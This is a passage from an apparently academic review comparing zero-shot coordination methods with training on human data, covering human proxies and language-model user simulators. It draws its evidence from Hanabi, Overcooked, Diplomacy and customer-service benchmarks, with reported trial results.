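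Neither method can determine which side of the road a driver should use. A and B are symmetrical in the matching game, so every strategy scores one half under other-play. Off-belief learning requires players to move in turn, so the designer has to order them while hiding the first player's choice from the second. With a random base policy, neither player then has a reason to favour either side, so both choose at random. A fictitious co-play agent opens with whichever side happened to be more common in its pool.

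People who meet repeatedly can settle on conventions as they go. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that off-belief learning does not capture how people form conventions within a game, and Chirra and colleagues make the same criticism of existing zero-shot methods in general.

### Zero-shot coordination restricts the partners too

Zero-shot coordination assumes that the partner was also optimised for it, by the same general approach. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the importance of this assumption with the game of ten levers. An other-play agent scores 0.9 with another other-play agent but 0 with any self-play agent, because self-play agents never pull the 0.9 lever. An agent built as a best response to self-play agents would choose at random among the nine 1-point levers and score 0.11 with them. It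 would score 0 with an other-play agent, even though each is the right agent for the partners its designer assumed.

Both camps therefore avoid the no-free-lunch result by restricting the set of possible partners, one to a population of people and the other to agents produced by an agreed method.

Treutlein and colleagues want their agents to work with people. They reason that people who have never met often manage to coordinate by thinking independently along similar lines, which they model as separate training runs that share a method. On this view, finding the general principles behind human coordination would be more useful than fitting a model of people to each new problem. The weakness in this argument is that people also use labels, which the lever game removes. If the levers were numbered, many people might pull number 1. Similarly, people asked where they would look for a friend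 they had lost in New York draw on what they know about the city.

The restriction to a shared method is also harder to define than it looks. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game in which two players each pull one of two levers, twice, scoring 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. After the first round, each sees what the other pulled. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so both players start at random. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their pull or by both switching. Either plan scores 0.5 on average, because the first round averages 0 and the players match in the second round by following the plan in half of all games. The two plans are therefore equally good under other-play, and separate runs produced different ones. A repeater paired with a switcher scores −0.5 on average, because a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second.

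To fix this, each designer can train several agents with other-play, rate them with a tie-breaking function that all the designers share, and keep the agent with the highest rating. Treutlein and colleagues prove that this solves the problem as Hu and colleagues described it, but they reject it because the shared function can be arbitrary. In their experiments it was a neural network with random weights generated from a fixed seed, and sharing a seed is the kind of prior arrangement that zero-shot coordination is supposed to exclude. They propose a new definition that lets designers share high-level ideas but not seeds, parameters or code. They acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague and that the definition has no straightforward formal version.

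This is a serious problem for the claim that zero-shot coordination is the better-posed target. Every agent has a definite score with a specified population of people, but two designers who agree to use other-play have no comparable way to decide whether "repeat whatever worked" is a high-level idea they may share or an arbitrary tie-break.

Standard methods also assume that the designers know exactly the same game. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* that for trained agents this means sharing an exact copy of the simulator. Rescue robots from several manufacturers, working together after an earthquake, would not meet that condition. Anwar and colleagues give each agent a slightly wrong description of the game and train it to coordinate anyway, but the designers still have to share a model of the errors in those descriptions.

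### Do separate implementations agree?

Inter-seed cross-play pairs agents from different runs of the same program, so it cannot show whether agents would still coordinate if their designers shared an idea but no code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this for other-play in Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They made 22 implementations by varying details such as network type, initial weights and learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each. They discarded 11 whose agents did badly even in self-play, which a competent designer would also do.

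Agents from the remaining implementations averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one, a difference well within the margin of error. At least for this method and game, inter-seed cross-play is a reasonable substitute for cross-play between implementations.

However, all 22 implementations came from one team working through a list of known options. Independent teams might interpret the method differently or identify different symmetries. Wolski and colleagues also note that they tested only one game, one learning algorithm and one coordination method.

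An agent that plays well with other agents may still play poorly with people. The self-play agent that averaged 9.15 points with the board game club had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

### Human conventions and off-belief learning

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, compared the conventions of human Hanabi players with those of off-belief learning at levels 1 to 5. For each card played, they calculated the exact probability that the play would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They averaged these probabilities over many plays and subtracted the actual failure rate to get the convention gap, in percentage points. In their illustration, five plays have failure probabilities of 40, 40, 40, 20 and 60 per cent, which average 40. If only one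 of the five fails, the actual rate is 20 per cent and the gap is 20 points.

A positive gap means players knew more than the literal content of the hints, presumably because they also inferred something from their partner's choice of hint. The gap does not measure skill, since level-5 agents scored higher than the human teams (24.16 against 18.52) but had a smaller gap.

The human data covered 9,017 plays from 425 games on a public website, and the overall gap for people was 26.2 points. For the agents, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Much of the similarity between people and level 5 agents comes from one common situation, where a player plays a card immediately after a colour hint about it. In that situation, the gap was 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level 5. In the situations where both groups use conventions, people were not significantly closer to level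 5 than to level 2.

This result strongly supports the general approach. The agents learned from the rules, without any record of human play, that a colour hint means "play this card", and they use this convention about as successfully as people do.

The largest difference involved what players call a finesse, where a player hints about one card to signal that the partner should play another from an agreed position. When people played a card straight after a colour hint about a different card, the gap was 61.3 percentage points, against 13.7 for level 5. In the clearest cases, where no hint had ever touched the card, the literal probability of failure was 69.6 per cent, but people failed 5.7 per cent of the time. No level of off-belief learning had a gap nearly as large as the human one, and level 5 rarely made such plays. These plays are uncommon among people too, at about 4 per cent of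 the total if number hints are included, so an agent that cannot understand them may not lose many points. Fukushima and Puphal did not test this by pairing the agents with people.

They suggest that the method may be the obstacle. Off-belief learning interprets a hint as if the base policy had given it. If that policy never uses a hint about one card to mean another, the next level has no basis for interpreting it that way, and adding levels does not obviously help.

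However, the players on this website had been taught a system of conventions, published by their community, that includes the finesse, so the results describe trained players and not people in general. Fukushima and Puphal found the same pattern in another 1,858 games, but these came from the same community. A designer whose agent will play with this community could give the agent the published guide, as Chirra and colleagues did. An agent for casual players may not need the finesse.

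Casual players could cause a different problem. Fukushima and Puphal also paired the agents with each other, and levels 2 to 5 worked well together. But level-1 agents give and read hints literally, and a level-5 agent paired with one scored 19.33, less than the 21.09 that two level-1 agents scored together. The level-5 agent treated its partner's colour hints as instructions to play, and 13.3 per cent of those plays failed, compared with about 1 per cent when it played with a copy of itself. A beginner who hints "red" only to say that a card is red could have the same effect. The designer therefore needs some idea of how the agent's partners use hints before choosing a level.

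## Can people be modelled well enough?

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice games than people can play with an agent. Dizdarević and colleagues trained each of their two-player Hanabi agents on five billion moves, or about 76 million games. Their dataset of human play, very large for this field, contains 147,621 games. Designers who want an agent to work with people therefore train it with a human proxy, a model that stands in for people, and any error in the proxy can become an error in the agent.

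### Copying recorded play

The usual way to build a proxy starts with behavioural cloning. Each recorded move becomes a training example. The input is everything the player had seen up to that point (the history h), and the label is the action a that the player took. A neural network π learns to minimise

the average of −log π(a | h) over all recorded moves,

which is small when the network gives high probability to the moves people made. To play, the clone takes its most probable action at each turn. The training ignores the score, so a harmless wrong prediction counts as much as a disastrous one.

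A clone's errors also compound. The recordings cover situations that people get into, so a move that a person would not have made can lead to a situation they don't cover. The clone's predictions are worse there, which makes another bad move more likely. Suppose a clone errs on 1 per cent of moves in familiar situations. In a game of 65 moves, it would make 0.65 errors on average if every situation stayed familiar, but about nine if its first error led to unfamiliar situations for the rest of the game and it erred half the time in them.

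Dizdarević and colleagues' clones show how large this effect can be. The two-player clones predicted 67 per cent of human moves in games kept out of training, which is good for a game that often offers several sensible moves. But when each played with a copy of itself, one scored zero in 11 per cent of games and the other in 18 per cent. The two three-player clones scored zero in 66 and 76 per cent. No team in the recordings scored zero. The three-player clones had less than half as many games to learn from, and each played with two other clones that could also make mistakes.

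### Using the clone in training

A clone that plays badly can still be a useful practice partner. In Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked experiment, for example, the agent learned a best response to the clone. Dizdarević and colleagues applied this method to Hanabi. They started training with self-play and gradually replaced it with games against the clone, because Carroll and colleagues had found that this improved the result.

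Human-regularised training improves the clone itself. The new agent starts as a copy of the clone and continues with reinforcement learning in self-play, but pays a penalty for moving away from the clone's behaviour. It minimises

(1 − λ) × L + λ × D(clone ‖ agent).

L is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the agent learns to score more. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from the clone's. In a given situation it is

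the sum over actions a of π_clone(a) × log [π_clone(a) / π_agent(a)].

Suppose the clone gives one hint 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. If the agent gives the common hint 99 per cent of the time, D is 0.14. If it swaps the clone's two frequencies, D is 1.76. The penalty is therefore small for dropping an occasional blunder and large for reversing a habit. It is just as small for dropping a rare but useful convention, so the agent may drop that too unless the reward favours keeping it.

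The weight λ sets the balance. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears, and the method becomes self-play with an unusual starting point. At λ = 1 the reward disappears, and the agent can do no better than reproduce the clone, mistakes included. Dizdarević and colleagues trained eight two-player agents from one clone, changing only λ. These are the results for five of them, with 5,000 self-play games each:

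| λ | Perfect games | Games scoring zero | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

The clone predicted 67.4 per cent of human moves and averaged 19.53 points in self-play, while the agent with λ = 0.13 averaged 23.42. The agents with λ = 0 and 0.01 also outscored the clone in self-play but did badly when paired with it, so starting from human play was not enough to preserve human conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in Diplomacy.

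A designer cannot choose λ from the score alone. With λ above 0.13, the agents predicted people slightly better but scored slightly worse, and the best compromise depends on how much a real partner would mind a small loss in either.

### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Dizdarević and colleagues used human-regularised training to build a public test of cooperation with people in the card game Hanabi. Tests with real players are expensive and hard to repeat, and earlier researchers had kept their proxies for human players private, so nobody could compare results. The public test offers everyone the same proxies.

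Dizdarević and colleagues used 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, whose players share a published set of conventions. They built two proxies for each version of the game, with different networks and values of λ between 0.1 and 0.3. Regularised training removed nearly all the collapses, and the proxies scored zero in at most 0.34 per cent of self-play games. Average scores rose from about 19 to almost 23 with two players, and from about 6 to 21 with three.

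Entrants can train on 3,079 of the human games. They register their experiment in advance and then get one run of 1,000 games with the proxies, played through a server. The proxies and the rest of the data stay private, so entrants cannot tune their agents to the test. In an optional second part, the agent predicts moves in human games it has not seen.

Improving a clone by reinforcement learning could have made it less human, so Dizdarević and colleagues ran several checks:

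- The two-player proxies predicted 63 per cent of human moves in games kept out of training, four points fewer than the clones. The human move was among their four most likely choices 95 per cent of the time.
- When they had a token to spend, they gave a hint on 45 and 48 per cent of turns, against 47 per cent for people. They also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.
- They worked well with clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself and 18.92 alongside two proxies.
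- In one game that the researchers went through move by move, 88 per cent of the proxies' moves followed the community's conventions. Most of the failures came from confusing one convention with another, which people do too.

The proxies stayed close to recorded play. But every recorded game was between people who shared the conventions, and an AI agent often plays moves that such a partner would not. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the proxies' networks take account of the whole game so far, which lets a proxy react to a partner's odd moves. However, the recordings contain little evidence of how a person would react to them. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate validation is direct play with people, which they leave to future work.

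### How much data is enough?

The challenge's first two-player results compare methods that use human data with methods that don't. The last two rows are reference points that use the private games.

| Method | Two-player human games available | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious co-play | none | 14.01 |
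| Other-play | none | 13.91 |
| Human-regularised training | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Best response to a clone, full data | 101,096 | 22.59 |
| The proxies themselves | 101,096 | 22.76 |

With 1,858 human games, off-belief learning, which uses no human data, scored higher than best response to a clone trained on those games. With the full dataset, best response scored about a point and a half higher than off-belief learning. The extra data raised the clone's accuracy at predicting human moves from 46 to 67 per cent. If each doubling of the data raised best response's score by the same amount, it would overtake off-belief learning at around 14,000 games. Two measurements cannot establish that curve, but they suggest that whether human data helps depends on how much there is.

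The small dataset hurt some uses of the clone much more than others. On its own, the clone was almost useless. Human-regularised training did only moderately well, perhaps because the penalty kept the agent's play close to that of a poor model. The best response to the clone scored far higher, although it predicted only 25 per cent of human moves. It had learned to play with the clone but did not have to imitate it.

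The problem is harder in three-player Hanabi. With 1,221 games, best response averaged 11.89 and human-regularised training averaged 14.03. With the full data, best response reached 18.80. Dizdarević and colleagues had no three-player version of off-belief learning to compare. The highest score among the ordinary entries was 14.62, from the language model DeepSeek-R1, which chose its moves after reading a description of the conventions. That score comes from only 100 games, and the same model scored 9.91 with two players.

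The two-player comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, the best response that scored 22.59 trained with a clone made from the same recordings as the proxies. If the clone and the proxies share an error, the agent could have learned to rely on it and scored higher in the test as a result. Second, the score for off-belief learning varies between measurements. Chirra and colleagues averaged over four trained copies of the level-4 agent and got 19.70 with the challenge's two-player proxies, so off-belief learning's lead over the small-data best response is not much larger than the difference between two measurements of off-belief learning itself.

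Written conventions can replace recorded games. Chirra and colleagues had a language model write a program that plays by the Hanabi community's beginner conventions, then trained a neural network by self-play with an added term that rewards it for matching the program's moves. This is close to human-regularised training, but uses the program instead of the clone. Without training on recorded games, their best version averaged 21.75 with the challenge's proxies, about two points more than off-belief learning in the same tests. However, most human habits have no published guide. For example, nobody has described how drivers negotiate a narrow street in as much detail as Hanabi players have described hints.

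### When the agent learns the model's mistakes

A proxy can be accurate on average and still mislead the agent that trains with it. Suppose a designer clones drivers from recordings in which people always braked in time when another car pulled out. The clone will always brake too, so an agent rewarded for short journeys will learn to pull out without waiting. It will score very well with the clone, but real drivers are sometimes looking elsewhere and may not brake in time.

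Training makes such errors more important because it favours any behaviour that scores well with the proxy, even if it does so only because the proxy is wrong. The damage is limited if the errors are small for every strategy the agent could adopt. Suppose each strategy's average score with the proxy is within 1 point of its average with people. Then the best agent for the proxy scores at most 2 points lower with people than the best possible agent, because its proxy score may be 1 point too high and the better agent's 1 point too low. But this requires the proxy to be accurate even for strategies that no recorded player ever faced, which good predictions of recorded moves do not establish.

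One agent can score very differently with two models of the same Hanabi community. Chirra and colleagues also used a bot that members of the community had written to follow their conventions. Off-belief learning averaged 19.70 with the challenge's proxies and 5.19 with this bot. A program written by the language model Claude Fable 5.1, without the conventions, did about as well with the proxies (19.34) but averaged 14.87 with the bot. A designer who had only the proxies would have considered the two agents equally good. Without games with people, it is hard to tell whether the proxies are too forgiving or the bot is too rigid.

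Hidden errors are likely in rare behaviour. Fukushima and Puphal also measured the convention gap for a clone trained on 1,700 of the challenge's public games. The clone had learned the most common convention. When it played its newest card straight after a colour hint about it, its plays beat the literal prediction by 59.9 percentage points, about the same margin as the level-5 off-belief agent's. But when it played a newest card that no hint had touched, it failed 95.5 per cent of the time. People make such plays when a partner's other hints imply that the card is safe, and their plays beat the prediction by 48.8 points. The clone had learned that people sometimes make this play, but not when they make it.

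Each type of play involving unhinted cards made up only about 1 per cent of the plays in the training data, so the problem would barely affect an overall accuracy figure. More data might fix it. When Fukushima and Puphal cloned the level-5 agent instead, the correlation between the clone's profile of conventions and the original's rose steadily, from 0.84 with 1,858 games to 0.97 with 20,000. The challenge's proxies learned from about 100,000 games and then improved through reinforcement learning, so they may have kept conventions that the small clone lost, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test the proxies.

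More data of the same kind would not make up for the missing games. The lowest score in the 101,096 two-player recordings is 1, so they include no team that scored zero by making three mistakes. The recordings average 23.09, while Fukushima and Puphal's own sample of 425 games from the same website, which they did not select by score, averaged 18.52. The proxies therefore represent these players in games that went well. An agent trained with them gets little practice at rescuing a game that is going badly, which may be when a partner most needs its help.

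### Modelling people's preferences

A single clone can also blur different people together. If half the cooks in a group always make tomato soup and the other half always make onion soup, a model fitted to all of them may switch between the two, which none of the cooks would do.

In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) model these differences without recordings. People have preferences that a game's score leaves out, but methods such as fictitious co-play fill their pool with partners that all try to maximise the score. Yu and colleagues instead give each simulated partner a hidden reward, a weighted sum that might favour tomatoes or leaving dishes on the counter. They train partners with many sets of weights, discard near-duplicates, and train the final agent to cooperate with those that remain.

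One of Yu and colleagues' Overcooked kitchens offers onions and tomatoes, and a soup that mixes the two earns nothing. Onion soup is the better choice because the tomatoes are far away, but some people like making tomato soup anyway. Agents from the other methods kept adding onions to pots that already held tomatoes. With a scripted partner that strongly preferred tomatoes, Yu and colleagues' agent scored about ten times as much as the others.

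The same experiments also show that tests with clones can miss an advantage that appears with real people. With Carroll and colleagues' clones of human cooks, the new method was barely better than its rivals. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how little of the variety in human play the clones reproduce. When 60 volunteers tried the agents, they clearly preferred the new one, although scores were similar in the two simplest kitchens.

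The designer still has to guess which preferences people might have. A hidden reward can represent a cook who loves tomatoes, but it poorly describes one who has misunderstood the recipe.

### Language models as simulated people

Designers can quickly build a proxy for a person in conversation by describing the person in a prompt and asking a language model to play the part. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, one language model acts as the agent and another plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return an order. The agent succeeds if it makes the right changes to the company's database.

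In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people. Three groups worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent, and the study compared them with 31 language-model simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. With roughly 500 human conversations, chance would typically move the human figure by only about two points.

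The simulators made the agent's job easier. Real customers often sent very short messages and left the agent to ask for details, while simulated ones tended to supply everything at once. For the simulator built on GPT-4o, 1 per cent of messages were short, compared with 29 per cent for people, and 49 per cent were polite, compared with 15 per cent for people. Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and customer ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers, which makes sense if their training has taught them to be helpful.

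A simulator's average can also hide errors in opposite directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of the shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, recruiting about 40 people for most of their nine groups. They sorted the tasks into six levels by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated customer, and measured the gap between that rate and its success with people at each level. For American participants, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0 per cent on tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation. Chance probably explains some of the gap on the hardest tasks, since five unlucky runs were enough to put a task at that level, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

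Seshadri and colleagues also found that the same agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent depending on which language model simulated the customer. A designer could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

Newer, more capable models have not solved the problem. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82.4 to 84.4 per cent of the time when three leading language models played the customer, and 63.6 per cent with people. Zhou and colleagues reported the same human figure using the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If both figures come from the same conversations, the stronger agent may explain part of the larger gap.

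### Improving and checking the model

These studies found the errors because they had something to compare the simulators with. A designer who has specified a population of people can measure how much a proxy differs from them, adjust the proxy and measure again.

Phan and colleagues did this with a simulator trained on human conversations. Some of the training data included people's own explanations of why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. The simulator also practised 13 realistic habits, such as changing requirements partway through or not answering a question. In their comparison, every simulator trained for the purpose came within 10.3 percentage points of the success rate with people, while every off-the-shelf model was off by at least 14.9 points. An error of ten points is still large, but training simulators for the purpose clearly helps.

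Better simulators can also produce better agents. *Persona Policies*, the method in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), searches for instructions that make simulated customers behave more like recorded ones and cover more of their variety. Human judges took the resulting customers for real people 80.4 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as customers from the standard simulators. Agents trained with these simulated customers had a 23 per cent higher success rate in live conversations with people than agents trained the usual way.

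Prompting a simulator to copy human habits doesn't always improve it. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to include the habits they had observed in people. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall index on a test of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The new prompt would have looked like an improvement without human conversations to compare it with.

A designer who aims for success with any partner cannot test whether the practice partners are representative, because there is no population to compare them with. Supporters of general methods can reply that they test their agents with people too, as Hu and colleagues did with members of a board game club. But a designer who treats those results as the final measure of success is aiming for compatibility with people and using the general method to achieve it.

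Researchers can check a proxy without repeating every experiment with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people try a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the agents rank the same. They also recommend using one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and another to test it, since a simulator can fit the data used to improve it and still fail to predict new people.

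The missing test of the Hanabi proxies is also practicable. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, ran a Hanabi experiment with 241 people to see whether measurements made without people predict which AI teammates people prefer. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 participants each played two rounds with another person and two with each of two artificial agents. A study with that design could use one of the challenge's proxies as a partner. If people scored about as well with the proxy as with another person, that would be good evidence for the proxy. To show whether the leaderboard ranks the competing agents correctly, the study would also need to pair those agents with people.

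## Which approach does better with people?

Neither approach has consistently done better in trials with people. In Overcooked, agents trained on human data came out ahead in 2019, behind in 2021 and ahead again in 2024. But each study compared different versions of the two approaches, which explains much of the disagreement.

### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and paired each of them with one of three types of agent in all five kitchens. All three types used the same learning algorithm, but one had trained with copies of itself, one in a small population of agents that learned together, and one with a clone of human players. The agent trained with the clone scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the others in the remaining two. Its overall lead was statistically significant, and in some kitchens its teams outscored pairs of people.

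One kitchen with two pots shows why the agent trained with the clone did better. The self-play agent only ever used the top pot, so when its human partner filled the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. The agent trained with the clone had learned to use both.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. A clone behaves more erratically than a fully trained agent, so an agent that practises with one sees more situations. This variety may have helped, rather than the clone's imitation of people. They thought this unlikely, because population training should also make an agent robust, and it hadn't helped. But they said that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

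Fictitious co-play tests this explanation fairly directly because it provides varied partners without human data. Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play 20 one-minute rounds each, four in every kitchen, with the agents in random order. The agents shared a network design and a learning algorithm and differed only in their training partners. One of the three alternatives to the fictitious co-play agent trained by self-play, another in a population of 32 agents that learned together, and the third with a human clone. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups overall than teams with any of the alternatives, and it did no worse than any of them in any kitchen.

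The agent trained with the clone beat self-play, as it had in 2019, but only tied with the agent from the population of 32. Carroll and colleagues' population had three members, and Strouse and colleagues suggest that such a small group may have lost its diversity. Fictitious co-play also reproduced the behaviour that had seemed to need human data. Where there were two pots, its agent used its favourite about 55 per cent of the time, compared with about 57 per cent for people, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

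This is good evidence that variety explained much of the 2019 result, but weaker evidence against human data, because the clone had little to learn from. Strouse and colleagues kept half of their five games per kitchen for a test clone. Carroll and colleagues also split their data in half, but they started with about 16 games per kitchen.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches again and then combined them. They trained a generative model of partners, a two-part neural network, on records of play. The first part compresses a game into 16 numbers that describe how a player behaved. The second part predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Drawing 16 new numbers from a normal distribution produces a new partner, so the designer is not limited to the players in the records.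 The records can come from simulated agents, people or both. To generate partners who play more like people, Liang and colleagues centred the distribution on the average of the encoded human games and adjusted the model to human play.

They tested nine agents with 80 people in one-minute rounds. One kitchen was Counter Circuit, among the most complex of the original five. The other was new and offered both onions and tomatoes, so a cook who misread a partner's plan could ruin the soup. These are the average scores for six of the agents:

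| Training partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | New kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play pool | no | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Pool rewarded for varied behaviour | no | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of that varied pool | no | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of human players | yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human games | yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generative model of the varied pool, aimed at people | yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

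The agent in the last row had the best average in both kitchens, so human data again did better by this measure. Comparing the third and last rows is a better test of the data itself, because both agents use a generative model of the same simulated pool. Adding human games raised the score by 10.0 points in Counter Circuit and 4.8 in the new kitchen. The first gain is nearly three standard errors, but the second is little more than one and could easily be chance. The agents that used human data also trained for 150 million steps, compared with 100 million for the others, which may account for part of the gain.

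The table gives less support to human data used alone. In the new kitchen, an agent trained with a plain clone beat the agents trained with simulated pools, but in Counter Circuit it lost to the agent trained with the varied pool by more than 20 points. Training with the generative model of simulated partners worked far better than training with the clone in Counter Circuit and about as well in the new kitchen.

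The result for fictitious co-play is the hardest to reconcile with the earlier trial. Strouse and colleagues found it at least as good as training with a clone in every kitchen, including Counter Circuit, where Liang and colleagues found it only half as good. Liang and colleagues used a pool of eight self-play agents, and Strouse and colleagues used 32. Pool size probably isn't the whole explanation, because when Strouse and colleagues cut their pool to eight, deliveries with a clone fell only from 10.6 to 9.1. Training time also differed, at a billion steps across five kitchens in the earlier study and 100 million for a single kitchen in the later one. The later clone was also trained on more human games.

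Both sources of partners can leave gaps. One method builds its pool by looking for agents that play badly with each other. In the new kitchen, it never found a strategy that used tomatoes, because a tomato cook and an onion cook can irreversibly ruin the game and the method avoids such pairs. Its agent scored 27.1 with people, and using a generative model of its pool raised this only to 34.7. Human data also failed when there was too little of it. In an earlier round of trials, Liang and colleagues retrained their whole generative model on the human games, and the resulting agent scored 91.8 in Counter Circuit but 34.1 in the new kitchen, where they had fewer games to train on.

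A fairer test would also account for how high a score each partner allows. *ZSC-Eval*, a test suite that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, compares an agent's score with that of an approximate best response to the same partner. If the best response scores 80 with a slow cook and the agent scores 60, the agent has achieved 75 per cent of what was possible. The suite creates test partners by giving simulated players different preferences, much as Yu and colleagues did for training, then selects partners that require different responses. This makes results easier to compare across studies, though the simulated players' preferences are still guesses.

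### Diplomacy

The evidence for human data is more consistent in Diplomacy. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained the agent DORA by self-play, without human games. In the two-player version, they invited top players to practise against DORA as often as they liked and then play counted games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73 per cent as France, the much harder side. Its overall average was 78 per cent after a correction for luck.

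For the seven-player game, they tested DORA with other programs. In a draw, a player's score is the square of its number of supply centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares, so seven equal players average one seventh, or 14.3 per cent. DORA and SearchBot, an earlier agent built from human games, each scored below that average when playing alone against six copies of the other. DORA scored 11.0 per cent and SearchBot scored 1.1 per cent.

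DORA was also a poor partner for other versions of itself. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained it again with a different seed, each version scored between 3 and 8 per cent among six copies of the other. A player who supports an attack gains nothing unless the ally makes exactly that attack, so two groups can each play well among themselves and still fail to coordinate with each other. Another of their agents started from networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play. That starting point largely determined which agents it could play well with. It scored 36.3 per cent among SearchBots but only 3.2 per cent among DORAs.

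A year later, Bakhtin and colleagues ran the test with people. They used human-regularised training to build two versions of an agent called Diplodocus, one held more closely to human play than the other. Both were trained on the assumption that some of the other players would stay very close to recorded human play and others would stray further from it to win. The researchers also entered BRBot, an approximate best response to a clone of human players, and a retrained DORA.

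In the tournament, 62 people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was an agent but not which one. Each agent played 50 games. The ranks below are among the 43 participants, people and agents, who played at least five games, and they adjust for the strength of opponents.

| Agent | Human data | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
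| Diplodocus-High | yes | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | yes | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | yes | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | no | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The figures after the averages are standard errors. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is 14 points with a standard error of 5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over BRBot is 4 points with a standard error of nearly 6, so we can't tell from the tournament which way of using human data is better. The gap was clearer in games among programs, many of them built from human play. Both Diplodocus agents scored 28 or 29 per cent, and BRBot scored 18. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot had adapted too closely to the clone and relied on blunders that people seldom make.

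DORA could beat top players one on one, but in seven-player games with people its result was only close to the average. It probably did that well, even though its conventions differed from theirs, because skill at moving units matters a lot even without reliable allies.

All four agents had the same network design. DORA planned its moves differently from Diplodocus, which could have affected the scores, but it still did much worse with human-like programs when the researchers gave every agent the same planning method. A more serious limitation is that DORA used plain self-play, and the tournament had no agent trained with other-play, off-belief learning or a varied pool of partners. The tournament therefore shows that human data beats naive self-play in a large game, but it doesn't show how the better general methods would do.

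### What teammates preferred

Scores measure only part of what makes a good partner, because people can make up for a bad partner by doing the work themselves. The clearest example is a 2021 Hanabi experiment, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, in which Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play with an other-play agent and with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and teamwork, and generally disliked the other-play agent.

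Neither program had learned from recorded games, so the experiment does not compare training with and without human data. It does weaken the case for using scores alone to show that a general method works with people. Other-play had looked good in Hu and colleagues' trial with a board game club, but that trial compared it with a self-play agent whose habits were very hard to interpret.

In Overcooked, preferences mostly agreed with scores. After every two rounds, Strouse and colleagues asked people which of their last two partners they preferred. People favoured fictitious co-play over every alternative, though its lead over the agent trained with a human clone was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). They also preferred the clone-trained agent to the one from the population of 32, even though both delivered about the same number of soups. Training with even a crude model of people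 apparently made the agent more pleasant to work with in a way the score didn't measure.

The participants' comments suggest that they valued partners that moved around them. One wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others stayed stuck until the person gave way. The fictitious co-play agent spent more of its time moving than the others did in four of the five kitchens, which is consistent with it getting into fewer standoffs.

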